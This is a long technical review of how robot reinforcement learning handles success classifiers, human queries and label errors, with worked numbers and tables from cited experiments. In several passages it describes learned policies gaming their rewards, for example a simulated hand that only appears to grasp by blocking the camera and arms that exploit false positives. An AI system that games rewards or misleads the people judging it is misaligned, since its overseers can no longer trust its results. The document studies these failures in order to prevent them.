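Late in training, most answers will be "yes", but this doesn't mean that no false positives are left. If a false positive were still the highest-rated state in 26% of intervals, ten "yes" answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Even 25 in a row would happen about that often if a false positive were at the top in 11% of intervals.

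A bigger problem is that the person may never be asked about a false positive that scores slightly below a real success, yet training can make it more common. Luo and colleagues explain why in their analysis of the robot that opened the wrong drawer. Training that keeps the policy close to its starting point multiplies the frequency of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores well above the outcomes it replaces, even if it scores below a real success.

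In this invented example, the multiplier is e raised to the power of the score.

| Outcome | Score | Frequency before | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer opened | 0.9 | 17% | 28% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.8 | 14% | 21% |
| No drawer opened | 0.1 | 69% | 51% |

Successes always score highest here, so as long as the robot succeeds at least once between queries, the person is only asked about successes and always answers "yes". Meanwhile, wrong-drawer failures become 50% more common.

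Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a simulated task of stacking a particular cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead the policy to exploit the reward model. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. These experiments involved no human queries, so they don't show how many answers would have prevented the problem.

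Labeling a random sample of finished attempts is a better check than labeling the highest-rated state. If 21% of attempts open the wrong drawer, there is less than a 1% chance that 20 random pictures from the ends of attempts will include none of those failures. But a random sample covers only places the robot currently visits. In the ReQueST navigation task, the false positive beyond the goal did no harm until the robot started from the other side.

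### What happens after a wrong answer

People also make mistakes. *PROVE* (2026), which presents an automatic way to judge whether mobile robots have completed a task, had a second person relabel 1,000 simulated attempts. The two people agreed on 95.4% of them. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time. At that rate, a person has a 46% chance of making at least one mistake in 25 answers, and an 84% chance in 75. The risk for RAQ may be higher, because PROVE's annotators saw the initial scene and several views of the final one, and could replay the attempt if they were unsure. A RAQ query shows one picture, and the highest-rated failures often look the most like successes.

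Suppose the classifier rates the image of the twisted arm in front of the camera at 0.99, and the person mistakenly answers "yes". RAQ adds the image to the labelled set as a success. This hardly changes its score, so the policy continues to receive nearly the maximum reward for reaching that state. A "no" might have lowered the reward from −0.01 to −3.00.

The mistaken label also weakens later corrections. If the classifier can't tell the twisted-arm images apart, and no other image affects their score, the best-fitting score for them is the share labelled 1. One later "no" lowers this to 0.5, a reward of −0.69, and nine lower it to 0.1, a reward of −2.30. With a query every 250 steps, those nine answers take 2,250 steps, over a third of the pushing run.

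In VICE-RAQ, a mistaken "yes" does more damage at first, but the damage can fade. The label raises the state's score sharply, as it does for a new kind of success. The score, and with it the reward, then falls gradually as the robot exploits the mistake and fills the buffer with similar states. Repeating the mistake slows this decline. After 1,000 visits, the score would be 0.53 with five mistaken goal examples, compared with 0.19 with one.

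A mistaken "no" in RAQ labels a real success as a failure. If the state was rated 0.9, the label pushes its score down nine times as hard as a correct "yes" would have pushed it up. The 80 goal examples limit the drop if the state resembles them, but the score of a new kind of success could fall sharply. Because RAQ queries the highest-rated states, it is then unlikely to select that kind of success again, so the mistake may last for the whole run.

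In VICE-RAQ, a person who mistakenly answers "no" only misses a chance to add a goal example. Forgetting to confirm a success in EvoHIL has much the same effect.

### Measured effects of wrong labels

Most measurements of how errors affect training come from other kinds of feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language models trained on automatically checked answers and concludes that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger can stop progress or cause collapse.

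If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, purely at random, the average gap between the reward for a correct answer and a wrong one shrinks from 1 to

1 − a − b

If a checker rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 40% of incorrect ones, correct answers are still accepted more often (60% against 40%), so they earn more reward on average. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the trigger "python", and the share of correct answers was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

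If a person answering RAQ's queries mistakenly labels a failure as a success, the classifier learns from that label and gives similar states a high score every time the robot visits them. So even a single random mistake can create a systematic error in the reward, which the policy can exploit. Language models' tolerance for random errors is therefore not very reassuring here.

Wrong answers did more harm in the robot experiments. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used comparisons between clips of a simulated arm's behaviour to train it to press a button. A program answered the comparisons and was set to get some of them wrong.

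| Reward | Success, 10% wrong | Success, 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the answers alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Learned correction added to a simple distance-based reward | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| True reward, no answers needed | 100% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues don't give an error-free result for the answers-only method alongside these results, so some of its shortfall may have other causes. But the drop from 16.0% to 2.3% suggests that a few more mistakes can make a big difference. The distance-based reward probably helped because wrong answers could change only the correction added to it. Goal examples collected before training may protect RAQ in a similar way, though only for states that resemble those examples.

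Another approach is to make training less sensitive to contradictory answers. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses each comparison to rule out some of the possible policies, but does so cautiously, so that one wrong answer is less likely to eliminate the right policy. The paper reports strong performance with 30% of the labels corrupted. This works when many answers address the same question. With 25 success queries, each perhaps about a different kind of state, there may be no other answer to contradict a mistake.

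Older robot experiments support the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, randomly reversed rewards for a simulated arm that had to reach a point. The arm could still learn when most of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as rewards for failures became more common. Part of the reason is that failures can far outnumber successes. If 10 of 1,000 visited states are successes, reversing 10% of the rewards for success loses one reward, while reversing 10% of the rewards for failure creates 99 false ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), simulated agents did worse with false-positive rewards for following instructions than with no such rewards.

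How much harm wrong labels do also depends on the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

A program can also use the person's answers only to guide where the robot explores, and not as the reward. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which takes this approach, the policy learns separately how to reach the places the robot has visited. Noisy answers slowed learning but didn't make the final policy less accurate. But the answers no longer define success, so the program needs another way to specify the goal.

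### A hand that only appeared to grasp

Some mistakes happen because the policy learns to produce images that people misjudge. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object using people's choices between pairs of short clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

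Some of the hand's clips happened to look like grasps, people preferred them, and training made that behaviour more common. This didn't require the hand to have any model of the people watching. In RAQ, an image that only looked like a grasp would be a false positive for the person as well as the classifier. The rule of querying the highest-rated state would select it, the person would say "yes", and the next query would probably show it again. More queries would then add more wrong labels, and asking a second person wouldn't help if both saw the same misleading view.

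### When the camera can't show the outcome

In other tasks, nobody could answer correctly from the picture, even with plenty of time. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to insert a multi-pin plug into a socket. The image from the fixed camera could fail to show that the plug wasn't all the way in, although an operator beside the robot could see this. The researchers therefore had the operator decide when an attempt had succeeded, instead of an automatic image classifier.

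Failures like this may be common in insertion tasks. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) found that 159 of 500 simulated insertions flagged as successes had failed.

An operator in the room can inspect the plug only if the query is about the current scene. On the real arm, the state in a RAQ query could be several minutes old. The robot has moved since then, so the operator has only the picture to judge from. Asking at the end of an attempt, before anyone resets the scene, would solve this. Smith and colleagues' coffee-making robot asked its questions at that point.

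Even if the person answers every query correctly, the classifier must give a fully inserted plug and a nearly inserted one the same score when they produce the same image. Suppose the plug is fully inserted in 60% of the labelled attempts that look finished. The best score for that image is then 0.6, so the reward is ln 0.6, or about −0.51, whether or not the plug is fully in. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for the last push. The classifier needs an input that differs between the two cases, and so does the policy if it has to decide when to push.

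Extra camera views are the obvious remedy, but there is little direct evidence for how much they help. Liu and colleagues used two cameras, one on the arm and one at the side, and the socket was still partly hidden from both during insertion. Force readings were more useful. Adding force and torque measurements to the policy's inputs raised its success rate to 93%, from 50% with only images and the arm's own position. The operator still judged success in that experiment. Giving the readings to a success classifier should help for the same reason, but the researchers didn't test that.

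### Letting the robot test the outcome

A person who wants to know whether a door is locked pulls on it. Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, trained robots to do something similar. Their interactive reward function is a second policy that acts on the finished scene until a picture shows whether the task was done. Training works as follows:

1. A person supplies physical examples of success, such as doors that really are locked.
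2. The program trains an ordinary VICE classifier and a first task policy, which mostly fails.
3. The program trains the testing policy on the person's examples and on the first policy's results. It earns a reward when the classifier, looking at the scene after the test, gives a high score to a real success and a low score to a failure.
4. The program trains the final task policy. Its reward at the end of an attempt is D(before the test) + 1,000 × D(after the test), where D is the classifier's score.

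The robot can also use the test after training. If the door opens when the robot pulls, the robot tries again, up to a set number of times.

Huang and colleagues chose three tasks in which the robot's observations leave out something essential. In the simulated door task, the robot can't see the latch and the four arms of the handle look identical, so four latch positions look the same. In the simulated stacking task, one of three identical-looking blocks is much heavier and has to go at the bottom. In the third task, a real nine-jointed robot hand tightens a screw-like valve.

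| Method | Door locking | Block stacking | Screw tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Interactive reward | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| Interactive reward, with testing and retries after training | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| Reward from the true state | 71% | 96% | 87% |

The robots learned sensible tests. Pulling the door correctly separated successes from failures 99% of the time, poking the bottom block did so 85% of the time, and trying to unscrew the valve 98%. The gains over VICE are large, though the researchers reported repeated training runs only for the two simulated tasks.

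The main drawback is the need for physical examples. The screw task needed one example and the door task needed 110, but block stacking needed about 7,000, partly because testing a stable tower often knocks it over. The method also adds little when a camera can already show the outcome, as with a mug on a coaster.

Huang and colleagues' robots didn't ask a person anything during training, but their idea could be combined with queries. The robot would pull on the door first and then show the person the result. The person could then answer the query from a picture, and the classifier would train on images in which success and failure look different. The test can be wrong too, since a jammed door also stays shut.

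### Making questions easier to answer

The highest-rated rule takes no account of whether a person can judge the picture. A program that also modelled how people answer could prefer questions that are hard for the program but easy for the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use such a rule, which they take from a 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues called *Asking Easy Questions*. It chooses the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the unknown reward:

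value of a question = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, here measured in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the program had an exact description of what the person wanted, so it is high when the question is confusing.

Suppose the program considers two reward functions equally likely. For a clear question, the person would say "yes" with probability 0.95 under one and 0.05 under the other. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, which would fall to 0.29 bits if the reward function were known, so the answer is expected to give 0.71 bits of information about the reward function. For a blurry picture, the person would say "yes" or "no" with equal probability under either reward function. The answer again has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the reward function would not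 reduce it, so the answer gives no information about the reward function.

Merker and colleagues applied the rule to choices between two movements. Every condition in their user study used the rule, so the study doesn't show how much the rule helped. To apply the rule to success queries, the program would need an estimate of how reliably people can judge each picture, which a success classifier doesn't provide.

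A simpler option is to let the person answer "can't tell". RAQ should then probably treat the state as a failure. If it discarded the answer, the state would keep its high reward, and the policy could learn to reach states where nobody can judge the result. Treating these states as failures will sometimes penalise a real success, but that is usually the less harmful mistake.

The program can also explain what information it needs. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who taught a simulated arm how to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between pairs of movements. In some conditions, a sentence before the questions named the feature that earlier demonstrations had left unclear, such as the distance to a laptop. After ten answers per task, the learned reward was significantly better with explanations than without. Participants also found the questions easier and the work less demanding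 with explanations, but they didn't clearly prefer those conditions.

Explanations can narrow a person's attention too much. In simulation, adding them to the standard method eventually led to a worse reward because the answers did not show how to balance the named feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature. In a success query, the question "Is the plug fully inserted?" could help a person notice a gap that is easy to miss, but they might then overlook that the plug is in the wrong socket.

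## Does the robot have to ask at all?

A robot can get success labels without asking for them. In robot systems published in 2025 and 2026, a person may label images before training begins, an operator already supervising the robot may confirm its successes, or another model may judge the attempts.

### Labelling before training

Several of these systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* as a method for training real robot arms. Before the robot practises each task, people collect labelled data and train a binary success classifier. The robot earns a positive reward when the classifier classifies the task as complete, and zero otherwise. A person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over the arm with a hand controller when the policy goes wrong. After 1 to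 2.5 hours of training per task, the policies had near-perfect success rates on almost all the tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer motherboard and flipping an object in a pan.

The operator's corrections give the policy better actions to learn from, but they don't label states for the classifier. If the classifier rates a failure as a success, the operator can steer the arm away, but the same state will still get the full reward next time.

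*PAKT* follows this recipe and includes the deliberate near misses described earlier among its negative examples. The robot earns 1 whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. A failure rated 0.84 earns nothing, whereas under RAQ's log p it would earn −0.17, close to the maximum of 0. But a failure rated 0.86 earns as much as a finished task. The method also multiplies a future reward by 0.97 for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.54 after 20 steps and 0.30 after 40. As in RAQ, the reward favors a false positive that is easier to reach than the goal.

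Even so, the final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on four insertion tasks, with 100 trials per policy. The frozen classifier in the Berkeley experiment never produced a working policy on the real arm. Several differences could explain this:

- The negative examples include near misses.
- The robot already holds the part, and starts within 2 centimetres and about 3 degrees of a fixed position, so it has little room to produce strange images.
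- The classifier's cameras sit on the wrist, where a twisted arm can't easily block the view.
- Demonstrations and corrections make real successes easy to find, so a false positive is less likely to be the first high reward the robot discovers.

No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. *PAKT* also doesn't report whether the operator or the classifier judged the final trials. If the classifier judged them, any false positives would have counted as successes.

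### Which failures are worth collecting?

Near misses take effort to collect, and engineers have several ways to get them. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures on five tabletop tasks:

- **Guided failures.** An operator moves the arm by hand through a failed attempt, puts the objects back, and replays the motion in front of the camera.
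- **Policy failures.** The robot attempts the task with its existing policy.
- **Human video.** A person fails at the task with their own hands.
- **Simulated failures.** A program alters a successful attempt in a simulated copy of the scene, for example by opening the gripper too early, and labels the result automatically.

Every attempt got credit from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, for how much of the task it completed. The researchers used each source to adapt Robometer, the general-purpose reward model from the wrong-drawer experiment. They then trained a real arm with each version on three of the tasks, which were taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. The original Robometer led to an average success rate of 40%, and the adapted versions to between 60% and 73.3%. Guided failures gave the highest average, but the sources that took less work to collect came close.

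Five or ten attempts per task were enough for these gains, and more data sometimes did harm. On a separate set of 250 labelled attempts, ten policy failures per task improved Robometer's scores about as much as five guided ones, but twenty policy failures made the scores worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures helped at up to ten per task and did harm at 25 to 30. Larger sets also meant longer training, which could have caused the harm instead.

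With five attempts per task, Robometer learned to rank attempts better from human video than from policy failures. This seems to count against queries, whose main attraction is that they show states the robot has reached. But the robot made its attempts before the new training began, when it had not yet learned to exploit anything. The experiment therefore compares kinds of ordinary failure, and the failures that queries are meant to catch appear only later.

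### Confirmations from a supervising operator

An operator who is already watching the robot can supply labels by confirming each success. Zhang and colleagues do this in EvoHIL, the system that kept working after the lighting changed. They use confirmed frames as positive examples and all others as provisional negatives, including frames that the classifier rated as successes and the robot received a reward for. The classifier's output never serves as a positive label, so a confident mistake can't reinforce itself.

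Four further rules limit how easily the classifier can give out a reward and how fast it can change:

- The robot earns a reward if the operator confirms a success or if the score exceeds 0.95 on two frames in a row, which at ten frames a second filters out brief errors. Either event ends the attempt.
- Each update trains on five negatives for every positive, with a penalty for moving away from the outputs of the original classifier.
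- The program accepts an update only if its balanced accuracy exceeds 0.92 on a held-out quarter of the labelled frames. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the positives the classifier gets right and the negatives it gets right.
- After accepting an update, the program moves the working classifier's weights only 10% of the way toward the new ones. If successive updates were alike, it would take seven to get about halfway.

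The slow changes keep the reward steady for the policy, but they also delay corrections. Unlike RAQ, EvoHIL doesn't recompute old rewards, so stored visits to a false positive keep their original reward.

Successes that the operator doesn't confirm bias the classifier, which Zhang and colleagues express as

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image)

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success that looks like this. The formula assumes that the operator never confirms a failure. If q is the same for every image, all the probabilities shrink by the same factor and the ranking of images stays correct. If q varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose image A shows a success with probability 0.9, but in such an awkward place that the operator confirms only 30% of the successes there. Image B shows a success with probability 0.4, and the operator confirms 90% of those.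 The confirmation rates are 0.27 for A and 0.36 for B, so a classifier that fits the labels perfectly prefers the image that more often shows a failure.

The classifier's correct detections can also give it wrong training labels. If it recognises a success before the operator confirms it, the attempt ends and the unconfirmed frame counts as a negative. VICE has much the same problem, because it labels the robot's own successes as negatives.

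The researchers tested the updates on a low-cost arm in a scene that changed twice during training. They measured how well each classifier agreed with the operator's confirmations, again using balanced accuracy.

| Task | Updated classifier at the end | Fixed classifier at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a piece of candy | About 96% | About 46% |
| Stowing a medicine box | About 91% | About 40% |

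The fixed classifier had become no better than guessing, which would score 50%. On the harder stowing task, the updated classifier fell to about 65% after one change of scene, then recovered.

These percentages measure the classifier against the operator's labels, so they don't show how often it was right about success. A success that the classifier recognises but the operator failed to confirm counts as an error, and the classifier's score goes up if it learns to repeat the operator's mistakes. The test frames came from the same growing collection that supplied the training labels, so some of them may have been in the training set. Each curve also comes from a single run.

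Task success is more informative. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of pushing trials and 73% of stowing trials. A version without the updated classifier succeeded in 70% of pushing trials and 47% of stowing trials. Each figure describes one selected policy, so luck in training could account for some of the gap. But the gap is similar on both tasks, which makes it more likely that the updates helped.

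The fixed classifier failed here because the lighting changed. The experiment gives no evidence that the policy exploited its errors. The provisional negatives should also reduce exploitation, as they do in VICE, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that separately.

### Another model as the judge

A model trained on many robots and tasks could evaluate an attempt without labels for that task. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, VLAC, which takes two images and a written goal. It estimates how much closer the second image is to the goal than the first, and whether the task is done. With VLAC supplying the reward, success on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

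VLAC learned its "done" judgments from successful recordings only. Frames from the first 80% of a recording were labeled not done, frames from the last 5% were labeled done, and frames in between got no label. These negatives are easy to produce in bulk, but they all show a task on its way to success, so a plug that looks inserted but isn't would never appear among them. VLAC's training for progress estimates did include reversed pairs of images and pairs with the wrong written goal.

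*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary video-language model with no further training. The program shows the model a video with a statement that the robot is completing a certain task, then reads the probability that the model's next word is "True". To detect success, it combines two scores. The first measures how much the balance between "True" and "False" shifts toward "True" from the start of the video to the end. The second compares "Yes" and "No" as answers to a direct question about the whole video.

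They tested this on 279 attempts, 150 successes and 129 failures, and measured the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

| Method | Chance that the success scores higher |
|---|---|
| TOPReward, larger model | 96.5% |
| TOPReward, smaller model | 93.9% |
| Robometer, trained on robot data | 93.0% |
| An earlier method without training | 72.8% |

At 96.5%, the average success still scores below four or five of the 129 failures. Whether this matters for training depends on which failures they are. Robometer also did well overall, but not on the wrong-drawer failures that the policy went on to learn. Chen and colleagues also warn that their scores may be noisy when a task depends on precise alignment or small objects, and convincing near misses are most likely in those tasks.

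A judge can also improve from its past mistakes. In *ATLAS*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to pick objects up from the floor, with a program that checked after each attempt whether the hand was holding anything. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed saved camera frames, looked for attempts that the program had counted as successes although the hand was empty, and rewrote the check. The researchers compared the revised check's results on 103 later attempts by the real robot with labels assigned in hindsight, partly from the robot's next look at the place where the object had been.

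| Success check | Failures judged as successes, of 72 | Successes judged as failures, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 9 |
| Revised by the agent using camera frames | 10 | 14 |
| Revised by the agent without frames | 7 | 24 |
| Statistical model fitted to earlier labels | 5 | 21 |

The revision cut false successes by two thirds, but it also rejected nearly half of the real successes. The last two checks produced even fewer false successes, mostly because they rejected almost everything. Of the 27 attempts the revised check judged successful, 17 really were (63%), compared with 22 of 52 (42%) under the original. That is a clear improvement, but if the check were used as a reward, more than a third of the attempts it rewarded would still be failures. In ATLAS the check only decides whether the robot should try again, so a missed success leads to one extra attempt.

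### Does a policy exploit these judges too?

ATLAS can't answer this, because its controller learns to bring the hand to a target position and never trains on the success check. TOPReward doesn't answer it either. Chen and colleagues used its scores to give more weight to the better parts of 50 recorded demonstrations per task, and imitating the weighted demonstrations beat plain imitation on all six tasks. But the scores don't change the recordings, so the policy can't find new images that score too high.

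The wrong-drawer experiment did find exploitation of a model's score, and the cup-stacking runs of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues suggest the same problem. The starting policy succeeded in 9 of 20 trials, but in only 1 of 20 after training with the original Robometer. If the two policies were equally good, a difference that large would have a probability of about 0.008. Robometer had rated the task about half done before the robot moved any cup, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked.

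In these runs, a person also labelled the outcome of every attempt, and the program combined that label with Robometer's estimate of progress. So correct outcome labels didn't protect the policy from bad scores during an attempt. This weakens the case for asking only about finished attempts when the reward also depends on unfinished ones. But the researchers didn't report how Robometer's score changed during the cup-stacking runs. The policy may have learned to reach images with wrongly high scores, or may just have had no useful guidance.

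VLAC's results show that training against a model can also go well. The outcome probably depends on whether the robot can easily reach the model's mistakes, and ordinary accuracy tests provide little information about that. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared their reward models' test scores on recorded attempts with the success of policies trained using those models, over 15 combinations of model and task. The correlation was 0.24 for detecting success and 0.40 for ranking attempts, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tests identified the one badly broken reward, the original Robometer on cup stacking, but couldn't reliably rank the better ones.

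### Passing some attempts to a person

A model could judge most attempts and leave the rest to a person. Smith and colleagues' coffee-making robot already worked roughly like this, because it asked only about attempts that its classifier rated highly.

We can use the ATLAS figures to estimate roughly what this division of labour could save. Suppose a person checks only the attempts the program judges successful, and always answers correctly.

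| Success check | Attempts the person sees, of 103 | False successes left | Real successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 0 | 9 |
| Revised using camera frames | 27 | 0 | 14 |

The revised check halves the person's work but misses five more successes. Since the person removes every false success, the more lenient original check may be the better first filter if the person has time. Ren and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

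Sending the person only the doubtful attempts, those with scores near the middle, would save more work, but like the ambiguity rule it would miss mistakes that the model scores very high or very low. It would be safer to also send some of the attempts with those scores.

### Training with nobody present

If only the labeling is automated, someone still has to stay to reset the scene, free the arm when it gets stuck and stop it from damaging anything.

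Some of this work is easy to remove. *PAKT* modified the clips on a computer's memory slot so the robot could pull the module back out by itself. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated the rescues. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, the program can guide it back, and if the arm gets stuck near the object, the program replays part of the demonstration. The guidance ends once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten such interventions.

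After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL inserted a USB plug in all 50 trials. SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and no guidance, succeeded in 20 of 50. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL also reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which uses a human operator.

But a person still supplied the reward in AutoSERL by marking successes by hand. The cup-stacking experiment, published the same year, also used a human success label. In both cases the researchers had automated other parts of the training, which suggests that a dependable success signal is one of the harder parts to automate. VLAC comes closest to working without a person, because the model supplies both the reward and the signal that an attempt is over. It still learned fastest with human help, which improved sample efficiency by about 50%.

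### What queries add and what they lack

Labelling in advance can cover only the failures somebody thinks of. A query can show a failure that first appears halfway through training, and the answer arrives while the policy can still unlearn it. But someone who labels beforehand can arrange the scene, look at it from every side and test the classifier before the arm moves, and nobody has to be on call afterwards. Queries may add little for a narrow job such as plugging in a memory module, where engineers can list most of the near misses.

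Confirming a success takes almost no extra effort if the operator is there anyway, and the confirmation applies to the current scene rather than an old picture. But an operator's silence is ambiguous, unlike an answer to a query. An explicit "no" is useful in RAQ but not in VICE-RAQ. With queries, the program can also ask about the states that earn the most reward instead of waiting for someone to notice them.

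A model can score every frame of every attempt, which no person could do, and it can start on a new task from one written sentence. But if the model gives a high score to a failure, it will usually make the same mistake when it scores that failure again. A person judges the attempt independently of the model, so even a few answers about the highest-scoring attempts can reveal the error.
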